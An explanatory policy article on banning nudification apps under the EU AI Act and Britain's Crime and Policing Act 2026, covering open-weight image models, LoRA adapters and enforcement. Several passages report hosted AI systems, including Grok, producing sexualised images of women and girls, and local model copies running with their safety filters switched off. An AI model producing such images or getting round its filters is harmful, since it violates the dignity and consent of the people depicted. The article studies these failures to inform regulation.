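# Banning nudification apps when open image models can do the same thing

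## How an open image model becomes a banned app

A nudification tool is an app, website or bot that turns a photograph of a real, clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Its output is a form of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (synthetic NCII), which means intimate images of a real person made or altered with software without that person's consent. If the person is a child, the image is child sexual abuse material. The great majority of targets are women and girls. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found 181 websites with such tools in March 2026. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that these sites together have about 40 million unique visitors a month.

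Laws against nudification tools are newer than laws against sharing the images. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law that bars anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify a picture with it, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The European Union's ban is in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

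The ability these laws target comes from general image models, and anyone can download several of the best-known ones. A law that closes an app but leaves the underlying model available mostly removes a service, which consists of the operator's graphics cards, ready-made settings and upload button. How much that matters depends on how many users are able and willing to make these images without the service.

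### What the model does, and where the filter sits

Most current image models work by diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to do this with much less computing power, by running the steps on a compressed version of the picture instead of on its pixels. Stable Diffusion, the model family that grew out of this work, runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

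Training produces a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A company can keep the file on its own servers and let people send requests to the model (a hosted model), or it can publish the file (an open-weight model).

Two releases from 2022 show the difference. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its servers, where it filtered prompts and finished pictures, required registration and suspended suspicious accounts. A few months later, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights with a licence and a filter for explicit pictures. Neither the licence nor the filter was much of a barrier, because a company cannot enforce a licence against users it cannot see, and anyone running the model at home could switch off the filter, which was a separate piece of software.

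The same holds for any filter on a company's server. The filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs, so a person who copies the weights does not copy the filter.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. They paired 660 pictures with nine editing instructions each and sent all 5,940 pairs to four image-editing systems. Two of the systems used the same open-weight model, one running on the researchers' own hardware and the other through the developer's hosted service. The local copy refused nothing, while the hosted version blocked 7.2 per cent of requests with a harmful instruction. Closed systems from OpenAI and Google blocked 81.6 and 87.1 per cent of those requests.

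Nudification usually starts from a harmless picture and a harmful instruction. For that combination, the hosted version of the open model returned a picture for 97.9 per cent of requests, compared with 18.5 per cent for OpenAI's system and 13.1 per cent for Google's. The test covers eleven kinds of harm, including spam and violence, and records only whether a system returned a picture, so these figures are not nudification rates. They do show that a company hosting a model can refuse harmful requests but may not do so. In late December 2025, Grok, the hosted chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

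### Fine-tuning, and why adapted versions are cheap

Users can change what a downloaded model produces by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the innocent example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and trains the model on photographs of cows. The general model that the user starts from is called the base model.

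Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it leaves the user with a second file as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft for language models, and image-model users took it up later. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one of them, *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices beside it: *B*, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, the rank, is small. The adapted matrix is

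$$W' = W + BA$$

The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so the two can be added entry by entry. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially matches the base model exactly and diverges from it during training.

A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 parameters. At rank 8, *B* and *A* each have 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 parameters, so the adapter for that matrix has 16,384, about 1.6 per cent of the original. For a square matrix the share is 2*r*/*d*, so it gets smaller as models get wider.

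*BA* can express only changes that combine at most *r* independent patterns. Hu and colleagues guessed that useful adaptations are mostly this simple, and their tests supported the guess. On GPT-3, a language model with matrices 12,288 wide, a rank *r* of one or two could be enough. The file saved for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions and their shared base model take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

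Hawkins and colleagues report that making an image-model adapter for one person's likeness can take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a high-end consumer graphics card. Those figures come from tutorials and makers' descriptions of their models, so they are closer to advertised minimums than to measurements. The models shared on Civitai, a large site for image models, are still consistent with them. Of the nearly 35,000 models tagged "Celebrity" there, 80 per cent were also tagged as LoRA, a type of adapter.

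An adapter is hard to regulate. It contains no photographs and does nothing until someone loads it with a base model, which has many lawful uses. It is also small enough to copy and repost in moments. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed links to sexually explicit adapted models that users had posted on an anonymous forum. Nearly all the links led to a single archive. Of the models there, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

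### Models that need no adapter

Adapters add what a base model lacks. A text-to-image model can't reproduce a private person's likeness on its own, and it may also be bad at generating nudity if its developer filtered the training data. When adding a likeness still took dozens of photographs, celebrities were the easiest targets.

An image-editing model takes a photograph along with a written instruction, so the input already includes the face. Image-to-video models also work from a single picture. Cui and colleagues link this to a change in who the victims are. They collected 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos from the forum over 41 days in early 2026, and 55.8 per cent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. Some of the gap exists because the best-studied earlier site allowed only celebrity targets, while this forum has no such rule.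 Their celebrity classifier was also only 88 per cent accurate. A shift towards victims who are not celebrities still makes sense, because these models need only one photograph and most people have that much online.

With an editing model, what would stop the request matters more than what a user has to add. The local copy that Yang and colleagues tested accepted every request. That does not prove it could draw everything, and people also fine-tune editing models for explicit output. But when a model can produce the image, the only obstacle is a safeguard trained into the weights or placed around them. On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of moderation in 3 per cent of the hosted demonstrations it audited.

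This affects how a ban defines its target. Training an adapter on nudity, or on one woman's photographs, is some evidence of its maker's purpose. But a general editing model that complies with a harmful request looks the same as one that removes a lamp post from a holiday picture.

### From developer to user

A chain of companies and individuals, most of whom never deal with each other, connects the base model to the finished image. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies involved into eleven categories. The following outline arranges the chain by party and leaves out the sites where finished images circulate.

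| Party | What it controls | What escapes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base-model developer | Training data, built-in safeguards, whether to publish the weights | Every copy already downloaded |
| Model hub (a site where users publish and download models) | Which files stay up and who can find them | Copies saved or reposted elsewhere |
| Adapter maker | Which person or ability to train for, and where to post the file | What others make with it |
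| App operator | Which model runs, which requests go through, the price | Users who leave for another tool |
| Hosting, domain and login companies | Whether the site loads and how easily people sign in | Operators who switch supplier |
| Search engines, app stores, advertising platforms | How easily newcomers find the tool | Visitors who already know the address |
| Payment companies | Whether the operator can take cards or in-app currency | Cryptocurrency |
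| User | The photograph, the request, what happens to the result | Copies that others make after sharing |

Kamachee and colleagues describe a cycle in which people download a model, modify it and upload the new version for others to modify. They also show a separate path, in which users with some technical skill download a model from the hub and run it on their own computer, without going through an operator, a host or a payment company.

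It is also narrower in places than the number of websites suggests. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification sites by the publication Indicator, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 used Google's sign-in. ISD found that 104 of its 181 sites used Cloudflare, and saw no sign that such suppliers knew what they were supporting. Shared site icons, addresses and support emails pointed to operators who run several sites each, apparently in part to have a spare if they lose a domain.

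The link between base model and app is the least documented part. ISD writes that the tools typically run on open models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, but the apps do not disclose which model they use, and Ding and colleagues knew of no study of the connection. The best attribution figures come from Cui and colleagues, who ran a commercial detector on images from the forum. It attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 per cent to Flux. The count excludes undressed photographs, which are what nudification apps sell, because detectors often mistake a lightly altered photograph for a real one.

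### Who a ban reaches

ISD describes a web of links that steers people towards whichever service suits their skills and willingness to pay. The effect of a ban probably also depends on users' skills and willingness to pay.

Someone who wants a free result within a minute has the least reason to persist. The sites attract these users with one to five free images, and only two of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from the United Kingdom checked visitors' ages. Kamachee and colleagues base their case for friction on this group, since many perpetrators are minors with little technical skill. They answer the objection that it is too late to contain the technology by citing online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't pirate a film can buy it, whereas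 nudification has no lawful substitute. But a schoolboy acting on a whim may drop the idea without needing a substitute.

Regular paying users are harder to deter. They buy credits or a subscription, commonly for $10 to $20 a month, know what the tools can do and have a reason to look for the next one. The operator also has income to protect and may have a second domain ready. Closing one site may delay these users by an afternoon. Cutting off payment across many sites at once should disrupt them more, and it would also take away the money that pays for the free images.

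Closing an app does not affect someone willing to run a model at home. Only developers' release decisions, the hubs' rules and criminal law on the images themselves affect this user. The group is small because running a model takes a capable graphics card, patience and a tolerance for technical guides.

On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, people who cannot make the images post a photograph and ask, and skilled users, whom the others call "wizards", often make them for free. A person with no money and no skill can therefore get images from someone who runs models at home, and a ban on apps does not prevent this. But volunteers can make only so many images. The forum's most prolific producer made 780 items in the 41 days, about 19 a day, and the whole board produced some 24,000, while ISD's 181 websites draw around 40 million visitors every month. Items and visitors are different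 units, but the gap is so wide that volunteers could serve only a small part of the apps' customers.

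## The European Union's ban on nudification systems

The European Union wrote its ban as product law. Its AI Act, a general 2024 law on artificial intelligence, works much like the rules for toys or machinery. Most duties fall on the provider, who puts a system on the market, and lighter ones fall on the deployer, who uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added nudification to the practices that Article 5 of the Act forbids.

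The ban applies to a system and to whoever supplies it. This fits an app with an operator and a price list much better than a model file on somebody's hard drive, and most of the open questions about the law come from that difference.

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1) has two new points. Point (ba) prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that creates realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. The consent must be explicit and cover that particular image, so agreeing to the original photograph is not enough. Point (bb) prohibits the same for systems that create child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Its only exception is for conduct that national law treats as rightful, such as police investigations or tests of whether a system complies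 with the ban.

Recital 12 sets out the limits of point (ba). Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which cannot override them. The person shown must look or sound realistic, but the setting need not, so the ban covers a believable body in an absurd setting but not a cartoon. It does not cover a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini if the picture shows no intimate parts or explicit activity, which leaves out many images that their targets would find degrading. Putting a new background behind an existing nude is also legal under Article 5(1b), because the change exposes nothing more.

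The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, adds that the higher figure applies, which is right for large companies. For small and medium-sized enterprises, however, Article 99(6) of the AI Act caps fines at the lower figure, and the 2026 regulation did not change that paragraph. A nudification business that qualifies as a small enterprise and takes in €5 million a year would therefore face a fine of at most €350,000, less than a month's revenue. An order to withdraw the system would probably cost it more than the fine.

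### Two tests for providers

A provider can violate Article 5(1a) in two ways. The simpler one is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material. The AI Act bases intended purpose on what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so there is little doubt about the purpose of a site that advertises undressing.

A system with another purpose is also illegal if its design, training or features make the banned output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get that output "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, and the provider must correct observed or reported misuse.

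The ability to make such images is legal on its own, and Recital 12 leaves providers free to develop it. The word "reproducible" should protect a provider whose system produces such an image once, if nobody can repeat the result.

Lawmakers did not define the important term "significant technical modification". Typing a prompt modifies nothing, while retraining a whole model on thousands of pictures is surely significant. But a user can also switch off a filter that runs as a separate program, or load someone else's adapter, and neither takes much skill. Both changes are minor if significance is measured by effort, but an adapter can be a very significant change if the test is how differently the system then behaves. Recital 12 slightly favours the effort test, since it calls for providers to plan for foreseeable ways round their safeguards that need no significant modification. Some ways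 of defeating a safeguard must then be minor, and switching off a filter at home is the obvious candidate.

### A narrower rule for users

A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. Recital 12 explains the consequences. A design studio that edits holiday brochures with a badly protected model does not break the law, though the model's provider might. Accidental output is not an offence either. But a deployer who bypasses a well-protected system's safeguards to digitally undress someone does break the law.

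Most people who make these images are probably not deployers under the AI Act, because its definition excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. The 2026 regulation did not change that definition. The rule on use therefore does not cover a schoolboy who uses a classmate's photograph, and it apparently does not cover a hobbyist who makes images for strangers on a forum for free.

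Criminal law has to cover these people. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing sexually explicit fakes of a person and then making them accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. States have until June 2027 to comply. Someone who makes such a picture of an adult and shows it to nobody commits no offence under the directive, although national law may go further. The AI Act's ban is best understood as a measure against the supply of nudification systems.

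### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12 lists measures that might count as safeguards, and it matters whether each one is built into the model or depends on the system running it. A developer can clean the training data and train the model to refuse. Both happen before release and change the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets their effects. The other technical measures require someone to keep control of the running system: guardrails on prompts, controls and filters on output images, abuse detection, and a channel through which people can report an image and get a response. Usage restrictions are a mixed case, since the developer of an open model can write them into its licence but cannot enforce them.

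Most of the list is therefore unavailable to an open-weight release. Whether its safeguards are still adequate depends on the standard, which differs slightly between the article and the recital. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Under recital 12, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital's standard is easier to meet, but it leaves open what counts as the state of the art. Hardly any open release could match the best-protected hosted services, while a developer compared only with other open releases could do very little and still match them.

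Providers have a separate duty to correct misuse. When people report getting round a safeguard, the provider should respond with measures that are reasonable for that system, given how the provider released and distributed it. The recital's example is open-source release. This concession is sensible because a developer can fix the next version and remove the old one from its own page, but cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers.

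However, the concession relieves a provider that publishes its model's weights of much of the duty to keep watching for misuse and fixing it, since it gives up the means of correction, while a provider that keeps its model on a server still has that duty. This effect is limited because the passage about release strategy concerns only correction. Preventive measures also have to be "reasonable for the specific AI system", but nothing in the recital excuses a developer from attempting them before release on the ground that it can't do anything afterwards.

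### Five objects under the tests

The ban is easy to apply to a dedicated nudification site, which is a working system with an operator and an openly stated purpose. The operator's one real argument is that the site is for people who want to undress pictures of themselves or of consenting partners. Under Recital 12, which is rather clumsily worded, the safeguards for systems meant to produce this kind of material should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box that the uploader ticks records only the uploader's word, and it is hard to see how that demonstrates the consent of the woman in the photograph.

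A page that only links to a nudification app runs no model, so it is not an AI system, and Article 5 does not apply to it unless its owner also runs the app. In *Targeted and Ignored*, written for the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on what they call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography, portrait or social media accounts. They want lawmakers to extend the ban to these pages.

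A general chatbot that edits pictures has many lawful purposes, so whether the ban applies depends on whether misuse was foreseeable and what safeguards the provider has. The Grok episode helped get the ban passed, and no provider can now call such misuse unforeseeable. The provider runs the model on its own servers and can use every measure in recital 12. It would clearly be in breach if it had no filter, but it is probably safe if it has good filters that occasionally fail, given the words "sufficiently reduce".

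The law sets no threshold for the cases in between. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the hosted open model complied with nearly every request for harmful edits in general. A provider whose system complied with nudification requests at a similar rate would struggle to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

#### Is a model file an AI system?

Article 5 covers only AI systems, so an open-weight base model has to count as one before either test applies. Recital 97 of the AI Act treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. On that view, a bare file of weights is outside the ban, however capable the model is. Under the same recital, if a company builds its own model into a system and markets the system, the law treats the model as marketed too. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes this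 as a hidden but significant legal fiction. It does not work in reverse, so marketing a model does not turn it into a system.

However, parts of the 2026 text suggest that the ban may cover some open models. Article 5(1a) includes training and architecture among the things that can make an outcome foreseeable, and both are properties of a model. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases by name, which would be odd if lawmakers thought all such releases were outside the ban.

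The two readings are easier to reconcile in light of what developers publish. They usually release the weights with code that loads them and turns a prompt into a picture, and often with a demonstration page. Such a package looks much more like a system than the weights alone do. But if this is the right reading, a developer could escape the ban by publishing only the weights and letting volunteers write the rest within days. The text does not settle the point, though a court might well refuse to let so much depend on whether the developer also published the code.

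If the release does count as a system, the developer's position depends on the kind of model. An editing model that carries out every request on a home computer can nudify a photo without modification, so its developer has to rely on whatever safeguards are in the release. The developer of a text-to-image model that needs an adapter before it can show a private person is in a stronger position, provided that loading an adapter counts as a significant modification.

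An open licence does not exempt a model from the ban, because the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover Article 5. Older models might fall outside the ban, since "placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the first time, and the first Stable Diffusion weights came out in 2022, before the ban. But the Act's transitional rule for older high-risk systems does not affect Article 5, so age does not automatically exempt a model. In practice, there is little an authority could order a developer to do about copies that left its control four years ago.

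#### Adapters and hosted demonstrations

An uploaded LoRA adapter can fall outside the legal category of a system even when there is excellent evidence of its purpose. Suppose someone trains an adapter on one woman's photographs and explicit material, then describes it accurately on the download page. The adapter still cannot run on its own, so it is even further from being a system than the base model is.

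Article 25(4) of the AI Act covers suppliers of components, but only components for high-risk systems, a separate class that is permitted but closely regulated, such as hiring software. It also exempts most components published under an open-source licence. On the most natural reading, uploading an adapter does not break Article 5. Anyone who combines the adapter with a model and offers the result to the public supplies a system and fails the purpose test.

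A hosted demonstration, which lets visitors to a model hub try a model in the browser, is clearly a system because it has an interface and runs without modification. If it undresses people on request and has no filter, somebody is in breach of the ban. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an audit in which seven of the nine top image tools undressed people in response to a plain prompt.

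The text leaves open who that somebody is. The person who built the demonstration and put a name on it fits the definition of a provider best, but the hub supplies the web page and often the computing power, so it seems to do more than store files. The AI Act also leaves in place the EU rules that shield hosting companies from liability for users' content until they know about it. A hub that had ignored a complaint would therefore be in a much weaker position than one that had never received any.

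### Who answers for a model without its safeguards

Koever (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has made a new development and is liable for it. The law does not state this rule explicitly.

Article 25 of the AI Act, which the 2026 regulation amended, comes closest. It sets out when a company that changes a system becomes its provider. Under its second paragraph, the original provider then no longer has that role for the changed system. But the circumstances in which this happens all concern high-risk systems, and nudification tools are in a different category because they are prohibited.

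The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks, also cover when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this happens if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which means at least a third of $10^{23}$ operations. A graphics card that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would perform $9 \times 10^{16}$ in the 15 minutes that Hawkins and colleagues give for a likeness adapter, about 1/370,000 of that minimum. The threshold also governs different duties, chiefly documentation and copyright policy, so passing it would not decide liability under Article 5.

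The ordinary definition of a provider comes closer to Koever's result. A provider is anyone who develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A person who strips the safeguards from an open model and offers the modified model as a working tool meets that definition and would be liable.

It is less clear how the rule applies to people who do the same thing at home. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so an authority could try to treat a hobbyist as a provider, but nothing in the recitals suggests that lawmakers wanted this. If the person publishes only an altered file, the earlier question about the distinction between models and systems also applies.

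The claim also understates the original developer's possible liability. Article 25 releases the first provider only in the high-risk cases it covers, and Article 5 has no equivalent. If the safeguard could be removed without significant technical modification, the developer may still be liable for what it released, alongside the person who removed the safeguard.

### The dispute over open-source developers

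While Parliament and the member states were negotiating the ban, some civil society groups worried that it would go too far. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy organisation, argued in an April paper that a ban in Article 5 could reach further than intended, particularly with open-source AI. It wanted providers and deployers to be exempt from liability when third parties misuse a system or break its protections, provided that they take appropriate security and corrective measures and their systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. Koever argued that liability for every conceivable misuse would cripple free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, also warned that the ban could affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models.

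Recital 12 addresses much of this. It requires providers to guard against foreseeable and repeatable misuse but does not make them liable for every misuse. If misuse takes significant technical work, the person who does it is responsible. The duty to correct also takes open-source release into account. AlgorithmWatch had itself accepted that a ban should apply to providers who neither install adequate safeguards nor act when misuse occurs.

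A gap remains, though it is narrower than the public argument suggests. AlgorithmWatch proposed protecting careful developers whose systems do not "explicitly facilitate" the abuse, which a developer can check before release. Under the final text, the developer of an ordinary editing model has to judge whether its safeguards are "adequate", without a numerical threshold or case law as a guide. A large company can pay lawyers to make that judgement and absorb the cost of being wrong, but a university group might decide not to publish its model.

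Shultz and colleagues, by contrast, want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They first argue that existing EU rules leave victims poorly protected. The rules apply only after the harm has occurred, rely on the person pictured to find and report the image, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the images are on small sites that are often offshore.

The two positions differ partly over whether developers can build a safeguard into a model's weights that a determined user can't remove or bypass. If they can, requiring one is a modest demand. If they can't, a strict reading of "reliably prevent" effectively bans publishing capable editing models, while a lenient reading allows almost every release. Lawmakers wrote a standard that can be interpreted either way as the technology changes. That flexibility is defensible, but it offers very little guidance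 to a developer deciding this winter whether to publish a model.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, and anyone can comment on them until 8 January 2027. Such guidelines show national authorities how the Commission interprets the Act, but they do not bind the Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what counts as a "system" or a "significant technical modification".

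AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a comment on the final deal, also criticizes how lawmakers introduced the bans. It accepts that the harms are real and severe, but objects that lawmakers put the bans into a file they had presented as technical simplification, although the AI Act already has a procedure for reviewing its list of forbidden practices.

### Who enforces the ban

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, splits enforcement with the market surveillance authorities of the 27 member states. Article 75 divides responsibility according to who made the model and where the system runs, and Recitals 31 to 34 explain the division.

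| System | Supervisor | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot from the company that trained its general-purpose model | AI Office | One provider, or one corporate group, developed both |
| An image tool inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | The platform's status decides, whoever made the model |
| A nudification site running another company's open model | National authority | Model and system have different providers |
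| An unrelated business that uses a chatbot for a banned purpose | National authority | The AI Office covers a deployer only if it belongs to the provider's group |

The AI Office has more power than Koever suggests in describing it as a coordinator and the national authorities as the supervisors. It has exclusive competence in its own area, where it can demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, search business premises, make a company's commitments binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach in that area can ask the AI Office to act, and must get an answer within four months.

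National enforcement matters more for nudification apps, which seem to run mostly on other companies' open models. The best-equipped enforcer therefore oversees the large, identifiable companies, while national authorities, which barely exist in several countries, are responsible for the small and often anonymous operators.

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *market surveillance authorities under ai act*. On 17 June 2026, the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine states whose designations were clear, twelve whose were partly clear and six whose were unclear. Some will have caught up since. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, over the summer, and Koever cites a report of more than 40 new posts there to cover the whole AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification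 tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in late November 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce the ban.

People and organisations can file a complaint or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission, so victims do not have to wait for an authority to act. This helps most against an identifiable company with an address in Europe. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services.

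### The first day

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an Indicator article co-written with Benjamin Shultz, reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites received an estimated 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about one in six of their more than 38 million visits worldwide.

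Mantzarlis and Shultz then tested ten sites. To avoid using a real person, they uploaded a lifelike, software-generated portrait. No site rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress it without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main response to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings that ask users to confirm they have consent.

At least two sites sent the photographs to a model that they labelled as an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is useful evidence of how published models are linked to apps, which is poorly documented. Unless Alibaba runs those sites, national authorities are responsible for enforcing the ban against them.

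The reachability check is good evidence that operators had not shut down or blocked European visitors before the ban, but it covers only two countries on one morning, and the traffic figures predate the ban. It cannot show whether enforcement works, because authorities had not yet had a working day to enforce the ban. Repeating the check in six months would be much more informative, particularly if visits from the EU had fallen faster than visits from elsewhere.

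The upload test used a generated portrait, which shows no identifiable person. Article 5 does not forbid undressing such a picture, so a site did not break the law by accepting it. A site might also run a check that only works on real people, such as comparing uploads with the faces of celebrities or of women who have complained, and a generated portrait would pass it. Mantzarlis and Shultz accept this limit of the test and write that it is unclear whether the sites can prevent non-consensual images.

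Still, nothing suggests that any of the operators recognised the portrait as artificial, so a site that really collected proof of consent from the person in the picture would have had to stop and ask for it. At least eight of the ten went ahead without asking, which is fairly strong evidence against the one defence a dedicated site has.

Mantzarlis and Shultz conclude that regulators need either to see fully how the sites process uploads or to have a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that volunteers donate. For pictures of adults, the ban itself should not prevent such testing, because point (ba) applies only where consent is missing. An authority could upload a volunteer's photograph without evidence of consent and see whether the site asks for any.

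## Britain's offences of making and supplying the tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 created two offences punishable by imprisonment, one for nudification tools and one for tools that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Both apply to a "thing", which can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form". A British prosecutor therefore doesn't have to show that a file of weights is an AI system, which is a difficult question under the EU ban.

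| | Nudification tools | CSAM generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | The same, plus possession |
| Test | What a reasonable person would think the tool is for | What someone made or adapted the tool for |
| Maximum prison term | Three years | Five years |
| Where it applies | England and Wales | The whole United Kingdom |
| Start | 29 June 2026 | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |

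### What a prosecutor has to prove

The government announced the nudification offence on 18 December 2025, and it is now section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It covers anyone who makes or adapts a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", and anyone who supplies such a generator or offers to. Purported intimate images are fake intimate images of adults that look like real photographs or film. A generator is a thing for creating them or for "facilitating" their creation.

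The section's test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. It does not mention what the defendant knew or intended. Design, adaptation and advertising are all evidence, but none is essential. Calling an undressing site an art project does not help its operator if no reasonable person would believe it. English courts usually presume that a serious offence requires some guilty state of mind, so a defendant may still try to argue honest ignorance, but an objective test leaves little room for that.

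Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence covers tools for both consensual and non-consensual images. Consent matters only to the defence, for which defendants must prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the consent of the person shown. Requiring "all" reasonable steps looks stricter than the EU's demand for reasonable and adequate safeguards, because omitting one reasonable step could defeat the defence.

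The CSAM offence has no reasonable-steps defence. Section 72 of the Act makes it a crime to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" CSAM or for facilitating its creation, and to possess or supply such a thing. The prosecutor does not have to prove that a possessor or supplier knew what the file was, but the defendant has a defence if they prove that they did not know and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who receives such a file unasked also has a defence to possession, unless they keep it for an unreasonable time.

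The offence that protects adults came into force first. In the Act's text of 25 August 2026, the CSAM offence and its Scottish and Northern Irish versions still had no start date. That summer, neither offence would have applied to an app that undressed only children. But the images themselves were already illegal, and real nudification apps also undress adults.

### A general base model

Neither offence covers a model merely because it can produce the images. A general model is not "made or adapted" for CSAM just because some users ask for it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on child sexual abuse material says the CSAM offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and describes its targets as offenders who optimise models for abuse. That assurance doesn't bind a court, and a developer who trained a model to produce CSAM would plainly be guilty. For ordinary developers,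 though, the assurance matches the offence's wording.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who had campaigned for the offence, complained in a parliamentary debate that it covered only files created deliberately and exclusively to make CSAM (Hansard, 2026). The Act does not contain the word "exclusively", so it could still cover an adapted model with a second, legal use. But she was right that the offence does not cover unaltered general models. A person who uses one to make CSAM commits a crime by making the image, not by having the model.

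The nudification offence is harder to apply to a base model. Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords that it would cover AI models whether or not generating intimate images was their primary purpose, so a developer can't avoid liability just by listing legitimate uses. But a reasonable person would still have to conclude that the developer supplies the model for making intimate images. It isn't enough that the developer foresees some users doing so.

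An editing model with a neutral description and some effort at safeguards would probably pass this test, but one whose download page shows undressed women probably would not. A jury could reasonably go either way on a developer who learns from complaints that people mostly use the model to undress others and then publishes the next version unchanged.

If the jury decided against the developer, the defence would depend on which steps are reasonable for a model that anyone can run at home. A court might count only what the developer could do before release, such as cleaning the training data. It might also decide that keeping the weights on a server was a reasonable step. The Act doesn't settle this, which is more worrying for a developer when the penalty includes prison.

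The law did not apply before 29 June 2026, so making a model before then is not an offence under it. But anyone who still offers such a model for download is supplying it now, which is an offence if the model meets the purpose test.

### An adapter file

The British wording covers adapters much better than the EU's. A LoRA adapter is information in electronic form, and it can facilitate the creation of an image even though it does nothing without a base model. Someone who trains an adapter on a woman's photographs and explicit material, in order to make fake nudes of her, commits the offence by making it, even if they never publish, sell or use it. The EU ban probably covers neither the file nor the person who made it at home.

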